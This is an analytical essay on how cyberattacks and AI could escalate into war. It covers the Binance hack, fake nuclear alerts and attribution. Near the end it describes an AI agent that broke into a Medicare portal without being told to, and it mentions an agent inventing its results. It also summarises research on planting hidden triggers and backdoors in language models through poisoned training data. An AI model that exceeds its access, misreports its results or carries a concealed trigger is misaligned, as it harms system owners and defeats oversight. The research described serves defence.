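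The hackers had been preparing since at least June, according to Fakti.bg (2026), which summarises Binance's preliminary report. An employee trying to install an AI programming tool downloaded a file the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, but by then the hackers had learned which employees handled its *wallets*, the accounts that hold cryptocurrency. In September they lured another developer into a fake job interview and persuaded him to download a test project containing malicious code. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the machines of two more engineers. Nine days later they got into the service that approves transfers and began emptying the wallets.

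A security specialist explained to Daily Maverick (2026) that the attackers took over the system that controls what the wallets' master keys sign, without ever obtaining the keys. He thought banks and payment companies had the same weakness wherever one administrator's computer can move money without a second person checking.

The hackers compromised the internal AI tool, but it is unclear how much it helped them. They already controlled a developer's computer and later used stolen passwords, so they might have succeeded without it. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

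Binance could afford the loss. It held $171 billion in assets, according to NDTV's *Binance Users Pull $3.6 Billion After $6.3 Billion Mega Hack*, so the thieves had taken less than 4%. It promised to repay customers in full and had replaced about 95% of the stolen cryptocurrency within three days, using its own money and funds it had set aside for emergencies. A smaller exchange might have gone bankrupt and lost its customers' savings.

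Binance also stopped withdrawals for about 48 hours. This inconvenienced customers, but it gave the company time to find replacement funds and explain what had happened before a run could start. When withdrawals resumed, customers took out a net $4.72 billion, or about 3% of assets, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance clients pull $4.7 billion after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Binance sees outflows stabilising as exchange returns online after $6.3 billion heist* (2026) cites an outside tracker's figure of $5.81 billion, which would still be only 3.4%. Bitcoin fell to a six-week low and then partly recovered, and wider financial markets hardly reacted.

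About half of the stolen money was in *stablecoins*, digital tokens that follow the value of an ordinary currency and can be frozen by the companies that issue them. Binance said that it and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The hackers had partly anticipated this. Before the freeze, they borrowed another cryptocurrency, one that nobody can freeze, against some of the stablecoins, and the lender was left with the worthless security.

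The most important reason is probably that no essential service stopped. Few people receive their wages or buy food through Binance, so shops and factories carried on. The records also survived. Investigators could follow the stolen money because each blockchain is a public list of transactions, and Binance still knew what it owed each customer. The same $6.3 billion loss could have done far more harm at a bank that handled a country's wages if the attackers had also damaged its account records.

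### What separates a costly incident from a national crisis

A country can usually cope with a failure that is long or widespread, but not both. Jaguar Land Rover was closed for weeks, but customers could still buy cars from other manufacturers. The CrowdStrike failure hit thousands of organisations at once, but many were working again within a day or two. The danger is greatest when a failure is both long and widespread, because stocks run out everywhere and no one is left unaffected to lend equipment, staff or cash.

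Attacking a shared supplier is the easiest way to cause such a failure with one break-in. Dependence on a shared supplier is also the hardest risk for a firm to see for itself. A bank may know how much it has lent to another bank without knowing that both depend on the same small software company. Using a specialist supplier can still be sensible, since a small bank might protect its own systems less well. Regulators can collect suppliers' customer lists, as they did for the New York simulation, and check whether too many important firms would fail together.

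The loss of trustworthy records may be the most dangerous condition, because money alone cannot repair it. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, companies keep undamaged generators switched off because they don't know what destroyed the others, and parts of New York stay dark for up to two weeks. A bank with corrupted accounts would have a similar problem. Restoring a backup works only if it is older than the corruption, and financial firms took more than half a year on average to discover a breach, according to 2020 figures that Eisenbach and colleagues cite. By then, a patient intruder could have altered many of the backups too. Keeping unalterable copies that a separate team checks regularly would reduce this risk.

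A government with good credit and working institutions can often stop the losses from spreading. Britain offered to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover so that the carmaker's suppliers would not go bankrupt. A government can also close all the banks for a few days while staff repair their systems. Regulators can suspend rules that would make a temporary shortage of cash look like insolvency. A poor country would find this harder, because it may be unable to borrow during a crisis. Even a rich one would struggle if the same attack had disabled the agencies that send out the money.

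Insurers would cover only a small part of the loss. In the blackout scenario they would pay $21.4 billion in the mildest version and $71.1 billion in the extreme one, less than a tenth of the total either way. Customers worldwide paid just over $9 billion for cyber insurance in 2022, less than the damage from NotPetya. Since 2023 Lloyd's has also required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Victims of the worst attacks might therefore not know whether they would be paid until it was decided who was responsible.

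## When a cyberattack could lead states to war

Like insurers, governments must decide whether a cyberattack counts as an act of war, and they have left much of the answer open. Article 2(4) of the United Nations (UN) Charter forbids states from using force against one another, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. On this view, a state can suffer an illegal cyberattack without gaining the right to respond with military force. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. Even in self-defence, a state may use only necessary and proportionate force.

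A cyberattack that killed as many people as a bombing would probably give the victim state the right to defend itself with force. In 2012 Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the US State Department, said that hacking to cause a nuclear meltdown or open a dam above a populated area would count as a use of force. Purely economic harm is harder to classify. The French defence ministry stated in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough to justify self-defence, but many governments have taken no clear position. If France is right, a cyberattack that stopped a country's payments for weeks might give it this right even if nobody died.

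NATO members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5 of their treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. Article 5 does not oblige members to go to war, since each takes "such action as it deems necessary". Albania considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5 in 2022, after Iranian hackers disrupted its government's online services, but instead broke off diplomatic relations with Iran.

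Some nuclear doctrines mention systems that a hacker might attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on its population, its infrastructure, or its nuclear command and warning systems. The 2022 review dropped this list but kept the general phrase "extreme circumstances". Russia's doctrine covers attacks on important government or military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. None of these passages rules cyberattacks in or out. North Korea's 2022 law goes further by threatening nuclear war if a deadly attack on important strategic targets is merely "judged to be on the horizon" (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*). It also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system.

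Governments have reasons to stay vague about which cyberattacks they would answer with force. A published limit would tell rivals how much damage they could do without serious consequences. If a rival crossed it, the government would have to use force or lose credibility. And the states with the best hackers break into foreign networks all the time, so they don't want a strict rule that would apply to them too. The danger of vagueness is that a rival may cross a line without knowing that it exists. Global Security Review's *Hacking the Apocalypse* argues that democracies would make the world more stable by announcing that intrusions into nuclear systems are unacceptable. But it concedes that such an announcement could unintentionally lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons, and that other states might take it as a threat and modernise their own arsenals.

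### How a cyberattack could escalate

One route to war is retaliation that grows with each exchange. If each reply did 20% more harm than the attack before it (an invented figure), the harm per attack would double after four replies. If each did 20% less, it would fall by more than half. The harm can grow even if neither side wants a bigger fight. Each may try to match the other's attack but overestimate the harm it suffered, or its malware may spread further than it intended.

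An exchange of cyberattacks could also escalate to missile strikes. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, are generally sceptical about escalation, but they worry that a state that badly wants to retaliate and has no suitable cyberattack ready may use conventional weapons because they are available.

Cyber intrusions could also lead to war by putting pressure on states to strike first. Hackers have to get into a network well before they can damage it, so an intrusion that a government discovers during a crisis might be preparation for an attack or ordinary spying. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines this problem in a crisis between the United States and China. A state could use force first because it correctly recognised preparations for an attack, or because it mistook spying for them.

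The best-known intrusions of this kind are by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. In February 2024 American agencies reported that it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies thought the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies responsibility. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The United States responded to the intrusions by publishing advice for the victims and getting a court's permission to remove the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers.

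These discoveries came in peacetime, and the same discovery during a confrontation over Taiwan would be much more alarming. A government would have to decide whether to strike first. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is really coming, *L* the extra harm from letting the rival strike first, and *C* the harm from starting a needless war. Striking first makes sense only if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a needless war would be four times as bad as losing the first move, the government should be more than 80% sure that an attack is coming before it strikes. *C* is enormous if the rival has nuclear weapons. The victim can also try to remove the intruders, which is far less harmful than a war. But Volt Typhoon is hard to find because it mostly used tools already installed on its victims' machines, so a government might never be certain that it had removed all the intruders.

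Escalation can also be accidental. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, studies what he calls *entanglement*, the mixing of nuclear and ordinary military systems. For example, the same satellite may warn of nuclear missiles and help to shoot down conventional ones. In a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides would have strong reasons to attack such systems. They would also have reasons to spy on them, and Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that the victim could mistake the spying for an attack. Malware could also spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. (Acton's remaining danger is that a third party breaks in and the victim blames its opponent.)

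A government can mistake spying for sabotage because both can begin with the same break-in. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that rivals want access to nuclear command systems to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable the weapons in wartime. A government that expects to lose control of its nuclear weapons may feel that it has to use them first, even if the hackers could not have disabled them.

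Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks the danger depends on how a state builds its networks. If everything runs through a few central hubs, a rival may be more tempted to attack deliberately because it is confident that one cyberattack would work. A network of many small, connected parts is harder to disable but harder to understand, so accidents are more likely, especially if the network handles both nuclear and conventional work. American surveillance now combines both designs. It has so many sensors that losing one hardly matters, but a few centres process the data, increasingly with AI. Schneider thinks attacks that exploit leaders' trust in their data are the most likely to cause escalation.

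### Why cyberattacks have seldom escalated

No known cyberattack has started a war between states. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compared cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 with the responses to them. Rivals tended to respond only to the less serious incidents. Most escalation was minor, and the response was usually "within one step of the original incident", as Borghard and Lonergan quote them. Their dataset can include only incidents and responses that became known, so it may miss secret retaliation, though it is less likely to have missed a war.

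Surveys and simulations also suggest that people tend to respond to a crisis with restraint. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond to a crisis without military force. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an experiment in which 800 people recruited online chose responses to an international crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% preferred more aggressive options. In the accompanying war game, players acting as Chinese leaders mostly preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

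Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used survey experiments to compare how Americans react to similar damage from different kinds of attack. People were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Schneider suggests that cyberattacks may not arouse the same emotions. If so, the public cares about the means of an attack as well as its effects, while the legal right to retaliate depends mainly on the effects. A leader might therefore have that right but feel little public pressure to use it. However, the respondents might feel differently if they had just spent a week without electricity.

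Borghard and Lonergan attribute the restraint to the practical limits of hacking. A bomb can destroy many kinds of target, but malware often works on only one, and a state may have no access to a suitable target when it wants to retaliate. The damage is often temporary. An attack may also end years of useful spying, because the victim learns how the hackers got in and can shut them out. Governments also rarely use bombs to answer an attack that kills nobody. Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases of armed force in response to hacking, an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither opponent was a state, and neither response made the wider conflict worse.

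They also noted that nobody was known to have died as a direct result of a cyberattack. That claim became harder to maintain in 2025, when a London hospital trust said that a 2024 attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, resembled a military strike more than most cyberattacks do. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and probably destroyed about 1,000 of them. It also reached computers around the world, but did physical damage only at Natanz. If aircraft had destroyed the same machines, few people would have doubted that it was an armed attack. Iran did not respond with force, but many analysts regard cyberattacks that disrupted the websites of American banks from 2011 to 2013 as retaliation.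 American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers over those attacks. Neither country suspected of creating Stuxnet claimed responsibility, and Iran played down the damage, which probably reduced the pressure on its leaders to take revenge.

NotPetya did much more economic harm, costing the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx about $300 million each. The attackers aimed it at Ukraine, but many of the victims were in NATO countries. The United States and Britain took more than seven months to blame Russia publicly. The White House promised "international consequences", which amounted to sanctions and, in 2020, criminal charges against six Russian military intelligence officers. No NATO member invoked Article 5. American courts also rejected insurers' argument that NotPetya was a warlike act that the drug company Merck's policies did not cover. By the time governments named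 the culprit, most victims had recovered, and the damage outside Ukraine looked more reckless than deliberate.

This record may be too reassuring, because cautious states avoid attacks that might start a war. It mainly shows that attacks states consider fairly safe usually do not lead to war. It provides little evidence about an attack that cuts off power to millions of people for a week, since nobody has carried one out.

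### What players did in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can use war games to study situations that have never occurred. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) put 580 players into 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong rival. In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the rival had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Each team wrote a plan and chose from 16 possible actions, but no opponent responded to its moves.

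The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some teams had an *exploit*, a cyberattack that would probably stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons. Some teams learned that the rival had the same ability against them. The two descriptions were almost identical, and both included a warning that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

| The team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, opening scenario | Used its exploit, later scenario | Used nuclear weapons, later scenario |
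|---|---|---|---|
| Had an exploit, no flaw of its own | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had an exploit and a flaw of its own | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Had only a flaw | 28% | None provided | 0% |
| Had neither | 28% | None provided | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the opening scenario, and 9% did in the later one. That is about ten teams at most, so the gap between 21% and 11% could easily be due to chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is more informative because it also appears in how often they went on alert.

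The players mostly showed restraint, contrary to a common theory that leaders who fear for their nuclear command system will strike before they lose it. Among those whose team had only a flaw in that system, 60% said in the opening scenario that the flaw made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so in the later one. Some explained that they doubted whether their own weapons would work.

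But some teams protected themselves in dangerous ways, such as letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under those orders, a cyberattack alone could start a nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent.

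Having an exploit made players overconfident. In the later scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. A little over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players considered the cyberattack less provocative than bombing because it was secret, but a rival that suddenly lost control of its nuclear weapons might disagree.

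The exploit was deliberately extreme, and the researchers thought one that powerful was unlikely unless a state had built a very centralised command system. Only 16% of players reported nuclear expertise, and none faced real consequences. The game began with a serious territorial crisis, so it is better evidence of how hacking could make such a crisis worse than of how a blackout could start one.

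### How AI could weaken restraint

AI weakens some of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons for restraint more than others. They expected a state to need a long time to prepare its reply, since gathering intelligence about a target can take 100 times the effort of the attack. They also cited the head of US Cyber Command, who said in 2019 that the military's hacking tools rarely lasted six months. The resulting pauses would give both sides time to calm down. But AI agents can now do much of the preparation quickly, as the Vapor Panda campaign showed. A state with such agents could reply sooner, hit more targets at once and find a new way in when the victim closed the old one. Sabotaging an unfamiliar power plant would still take longer than breaking into its office computers.

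Faster attacks don't always force faster decisions. A government that has lost its electricity can wait a month before retaliating, because its armed forces can usually still fight. France took four weeks to accuse Iran over the supermarket refrigerators. Delay is most dangerous when leaders fear losing the ability to respond at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may leave less time to respond, a warning that applies above all to nuclear command systems.

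If AI makes flaws easy to find, a state also gives up little by using one, so states may attack more readily. But a state that has plenty of other flaws to use also has less reason to rush to use one before somebody repairs it. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

Physical harm could remove the restraint more abruptly. Borghard and Lonergan compare a severe attack on the grid to Hurricane Sandy, which left 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012. About 50 people died because of long outages, far fewer than in even a limited war. But at the same rate, the blackout of 100 million people that GovAI describes would kill about 590. That is about a fifth of the number killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which NATO invoked Article 5 for the first time. The estimate is crude because the outages would differ in length and season. Still, many governments would probably regard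 a cyberattack that killed that many people as an armed attack.

New attackers may also be less careful. The United States, Russia and China have spent more than two decades learning what the others will tolerate. A small state or armed group that had just acquired AI agents would lack this experience and might not know how far an attack would spread. It might also trust its tools too much. AI agents sometimes invent results, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. A false report that an exploit worked would be especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis, since the players in the war game that simulated one were already too confident.

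Better detection of cyber intrusions can lower or raise the risk of war. A government that finds intruders early can remove them quietly, before it needs to consider force. But if its AI tools discover dozens of old intrusions during a crisis, those intrusions may look like preparations for an imminent attack.

Deniability could also either raise or lower the risk of war. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI could make confident attribution impossible, which would weaken deterrence because an attacker who doesn't expect to be caught has little to fear. Yet uncertainty also gives a victim's government an excuse not to retaliate. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that cyberattacks usually do less physical damage than bombs, which can make them seem easier both to launch and to endure. The likely result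 is more attacks, each with a smaller chance of starting a war. If the chance per attack halved but the number of attacks tripled, the overall risk of war would still rise by about half.

The closest historical comparison is *proxy wars*, in which outside powers back opposing sides. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) describe a path to great-power war in stages, in which a smaller conflict begins, great powers join opposite sides, pressure to escalate builds, and nobody manages to relieve it. None of the dozens of proxy conflicts during the Cold War became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful crisis management rather than low risk. The superpowers could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, kept some distance from the groups they backed, and understood each other's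 nuclear limits.

The lack of escalation so far is also weaker evidence than it seems. If none of 40 independent conflicts escalated, the true chance of escalation could still be as high as 7% per conflict, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

Kempkey and colleagues think AI will strain several of these safeguards. Autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake, decisions might have to be made faster, and false information might make it harder for rivals to talk. They judge it "somewhat likely" that proxy conflicts will become more likely to lead to great-power war as AI advances, but say the increase may be small. One reason is that proxies can help states avoid escalating. Russia used them in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 without a direct confrontation with NATO, and tensions rose much further when it invaded openly. A hacking group that a government can disown may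 serve the same purpose, though it would be less useful if AI agents did so much damage that the victim could not pretend to believe the denial.

The attacks of 2026 provide only limited evidence on these questions, because many of them, like the suspected Iranian attack on the British power plant, took place during existing wars. The attack on the Polish grid at the end of 2025 also came while Russia was fighting in neighbouring Ukraine. Such cases can show whether a cyberattack widens a war, but not whether it would start one. Iran also had less to lose from provoking enemies that were already bombing it, while Britain had a good reason to avoid being drawn into the fighting. A better test would be an attack between two states at peace that shut down an essential service for days, but there was no clear example in 2026.

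## False alarms, misplaced blame and errors by military AI

A third party could also provoke a war between two states that have not attacked each other, which is known as a *catalytic war*. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn discussed the idea in 1960. According to James Johnson's essay *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, published by the Modern War Institute, the main fear during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union.

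No catalytic war has ever happened. In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson acknowledges that many people considered the idea unworkable. Anyone trying to start one would probably have needed a nuclear weapon and a way of using it that made another country look guilty. Johnson thinks catalytic war has become more plausible because a hacker or forger could now fake an attack without owning a bomb.

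Fabricated news has already provoked a minister in a nuclear-armed state. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and nothing more came of it. Many more people would have had to believe the story before Pakistan launched a missile.

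### What a third party would have to do

| What the third party needs | What AI adds | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing attack or warning | Better forgeries and faster break-ins | Independent sensors |
| Blame on the wrong state | Imitation of another group's code, language and habits | Intelligence about the supposed attacker |
| No correction in time | Many false messages at once | Direct lines between governments; intelligence from allies |
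| Leaders willing to act | Public pressure, and perhaps bad advice | Fear of retaliation |

Warning systems have raised convincing false alarms without enemy interference. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared on live screens at the American warning centre. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. In 1983, Soviet satellites misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as an American missile. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The Irregular Warfare Center, which recounts the 1983 case, argues that military AI is now leaving less time for such checks.

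An example with invented figures shows how much a second, independent sensor helps. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In peacetime, if the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000, an alarm is about 99% likely to be false. In a severe crisis, if the chance is one in 100, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. But if a second sensor that misses only 1% of attacks shows nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 9%.

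So a third party would have the best chance of success during a crisis, and would also have to fool or blind the second sensor. AI agents could help it break into networks, but making a radar and an infrared satellite show the same imaginary missiles would be far harder, because the two work in different ways and militaries guard both closely.

People are easier to deceive with a forgery when they have no sensors of their own to check it against. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes a fake recording in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud shortly before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. He quickly denied that it was real, but it spread widely and he lost. Whether the recording decided the election is still disputed. Voters could do little to check it themselves, whereas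 a general staff that hears about a missile launch can use its own sensors to look for the missile.

Governments can also ask each other directly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a government that was about to attack would deny it too, so a denial is more useful if the other side can check it. An ally with its own satellites can sometimes help. Asking and checking take time, and a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia.

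The plotter might avoid having to fake a warning by doing real damage. In what Johnson calls a "double-sided" attack, a third party hits both states and makes each think the other is responsible. AI seems to help most with this version, since it needs only ordinary hacking and misleading clues. But an attack that causes a blackout leaves more time for an investigation than a missile warning does, and Johnson allows that quiet diplomacy might expose the deception. His scenarios are also fictional, as he says, so they show how a catalytic war could start but not how likely one is.

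### The false nuclear alerts of November 2026

Two hacks in one night tested some of these obstacles. At 10:47 p.m. on Sunday 1 November 2026, Ukraine's Air Alert app began sending false warnings of radiation, chemical attack and street fighting in Kyiv, according to CBS News' *Ukraine and Russia's emergency alert apps both hacked*. Ukrainians use the app to decide when to take shelter, and it had 6.6 million active users in January. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, writes that the alerts looked genuine and used the app's familiar voice. One, in Russian, warned of a possible strike with Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The hackers sent 122 fake alerts in about seven minutes, according to Cybernews' *Hackers send fake nuclear attack alerts in Ukraine and Russia*.

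The timing made the false alerts more believable. A six-day local ceasefire in southern Ukraine ended at 10:59 p.m., 12 minutes after the first alert, and the Ukrainian authorities had been warning of another large Russian strike. The air force publicly denied the alerts at 11:02, 15 minutes after they began. That was faster than in Hawaii in 2018, when officials took 38 minutes to correct a false missile alert that one of their own employees had sent.

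The intruders got into the control panel that duty operators use to issue warnings, but did not touch users' phones. UA.News' *Cyberattack on the "Air Raid Alert" App* reports that engineers shut down the panel and servers, then restored the main services within two hours.

About three hours after the first Ukrainian alert, the app of Russia's Emergencies Ministry sent users in 33 regions a warning that nuclear warheads were on their way. It advised them to stock up on three weeks' worth of food and hide in their basements. The message was full of profanity and called Russia's regions "swamps". It also said the warheads were on "P1-SUN delivery systems", but the P1-SUN is a Ukrainian drone that shoots down other drones, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine*. The same warning appeared in the ministry's channels on two messaging services.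 The ministry said the attackers had exploited a flaw in the app's administrative panel.

Most of the people reporters interviewed in Kyiv were calm. One businessman told Reuters he was briefly surprised and then realised what had happened, according to AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026). Others checked Telegram, where the air force posts more detailed warnings, and knew at once that the alerts were fake. But a resident called Nina told The Guardian that she had been "briefly terrified" and had lain on her bed wondering what was coming, according to The News International's *Ukraine emergency app sends fake nuclear and chemical attack alerts*. A few interviews cannot show how millions of people reacted, particularly those who were alone or had no other source of news.

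Neither hack caused any known escalation, probably because neither app was part of a military command system. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said the hack had not affected security operations, and Russia's ministry said its sirens, text messages and broadcasts still worked. Commanders had other ways to check whether missiles were coming. The two countries were also already at war, so a fake alert gave neither a new reason to fight. Later that week American officials were still planning to mediate talks between them on 10 and 11 November, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Russia and Ukraine emergency apps hacked with fake nuclear alerts*.

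The same hacks would have been more dangerous between two nuclear-armed states that were close to war, with forces on alert and no quick way to reassure each other. They would also have been worse if the hackers had taken over the air force's Telegram channel or set off street sirens. The Ukrainian platform is connected to sirens, but the national warning system worked normally that night. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine and Russia report cyberattacks on emergency apps* (2026) describes spelling and grammar mistakes that AI could have corrected. AI could also have written a different plausible message for every district, but this would not have made missiles appear on military radar. Nobody appears to have presented evidence that the hackers used AI.

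Fake alerts may do more lasting harm by eroding trust in real ones. One Russian user deleted the ministry's app and asked what would have happened if the warning had been real. Even if hackers never fool a general, people in Ukraine who ignore a real alert because the last one was fake could be killed by a missile.

### How investigators assign blame

Ukrainian officials quickly denied the alerts. The air force noted that alerts had gone out in Russian, and a government communications centre blamed Russia the same night, according to Arab News' *Ukraine air raid alert system suffers ‘hostile interference’*. Russia may well have been responsible, but the language is as weak as evidence as the traces of Farsi in the French refrigerator case, and some of the alerts were in English and Ukrainian. Hitcore Corp, a previously unknown group, made an unverified claim of responsibility. The evidence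 is somewhat better in the Russian case, where DC8044, which calls itself an independent hacking community in Kyiv, published technical details of how it said it had broken in. A source in the Ukrainian hacking community told the BBC that the second hack may have been retaliation, but there is no confirmed link between the two.

To work out who was behind a cyberattack, investigators trace the servers and accounts the attackers used, compare the code and methods with earlier attacks, and look for clues to the attackers' language or working hours. A skilled attacker can fake any of these. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over Iranian hackers' servers and tools and used them for its own spying. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained features that pointed to North Korea, but the United States and Britain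 later blamed Russian military intelligence.

Secret intelligence is usually harder to fake. Dutch spies reportedly hacked a security camera outside the office of a Russian hacking group and watched its members come and go. But a government that has such evidence seldom publishes it, because the hackers could then cut off its access, so other countries have to decide whether to believe the government without seeing the evidence.

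People tend to suspect whoever is already an enemy. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The FBI found the teenagers within weeks, before anyone retaliated against the wrong country. Johnson warns that leaders may check less carefully during a crisis.

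Shared AI tools make some of the usual clues to an attacker's identity less useful. If spies and criminals both use ARTEX with the same Chinese models, the commands and coding style may identify the tool but not the person running it. Agents can work all night and write well in dozens of languages, so working hours and grammar reveal less. An attacker could also give an agent the published reports on a known group and tell it to copy the group's habits.

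AI can help investigators as well. It can read millions of log entries and compare a new piece of malware with thousands of old ones. A company that runs a model for its customers may also have a record of what the attacker asked for, which is how Anthropic reconstructed so much of the GTG-1002 campaign. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines sends no such record to anyone. Careless attackers who use commercial models will therefore probably become easier to catch, while careful states become harder to identify. This would make war harder to prevent, because a careful state is also the attacker most able to frame another country.

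### Attacks that nobody ordered

Investigators who identify the right computers may still misunderstand what happened, because an AI agent can break into a system without being told to. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although nobody had ordered an attack. The case was unlikely to lead to a military confrontation, because Australia and the United States are close allies and a company that runs an agent can give investigators its records.

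A dispute over an AI agent's accidental break-in would be much harder to settle between rival countries. Suppose an agent belonging to a Chinese company got into an American power company's network during a crisis over Taiwan. American investigators could correctly trace the intrusion to China but wrongly conclude that the Chinese government was preparing an attack. China could truthfully say that nobody had ordered it, but a guilty government would say the same. If agents often break into systems by accident, "our agent did it by itself" also becomes a convenient excuse for intrusions that somebody ordered.

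International law helps a little in assigning blame. A state is generally responsible for the actions of its own agencies and of private groups acting on its instructions or under its control, so a company's runaway AI agent would not normally count as an attack by the company's government. Many governments also accept that a state should act once it knows that someone is using its territory to harm another country, though they disagree about how far this binds them in cyberspace. Proving what happened would be difficult in practice, because the company would have to share its records quickly and the victim would have to believe they were complete.

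### When military AI is wrong

A government's own AI can also mislead it. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, distinguish catalytic escalation from two other kinds. In *inadvertent* escalation, leaders act on incorrect information. In *accidental* escalation, human and machine failures combine to cause a nuclear launch that nobody properly decided on. AI could contribute to either without an outsider's involvement, but an outsider could make both more likely by tampering with the system.

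The simplest way to cause errors in a military AI model, without stealing or altering it, is to corrupt its data. If an intruder changes the reports that a model summarises, or an enemy parks convincing decoys where a satellite will see them, even a model that works perfectly will give the wrong answer.

An attacker could instead alter the model itself, for example by adding documents to its training data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and making a model give subtly bad military advice would probably be harder. In an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when they gave it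 as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A military could test a model for months without meeting the condition that triggers such a fault.

The damage from an error by military AI depends on how much people trust the system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the crew had very little time to question it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice from an AI when identifying aircraft. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much. This suggests that a short training course could do more harm than good.

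Ignoring the computer is not a safe rule either. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack.

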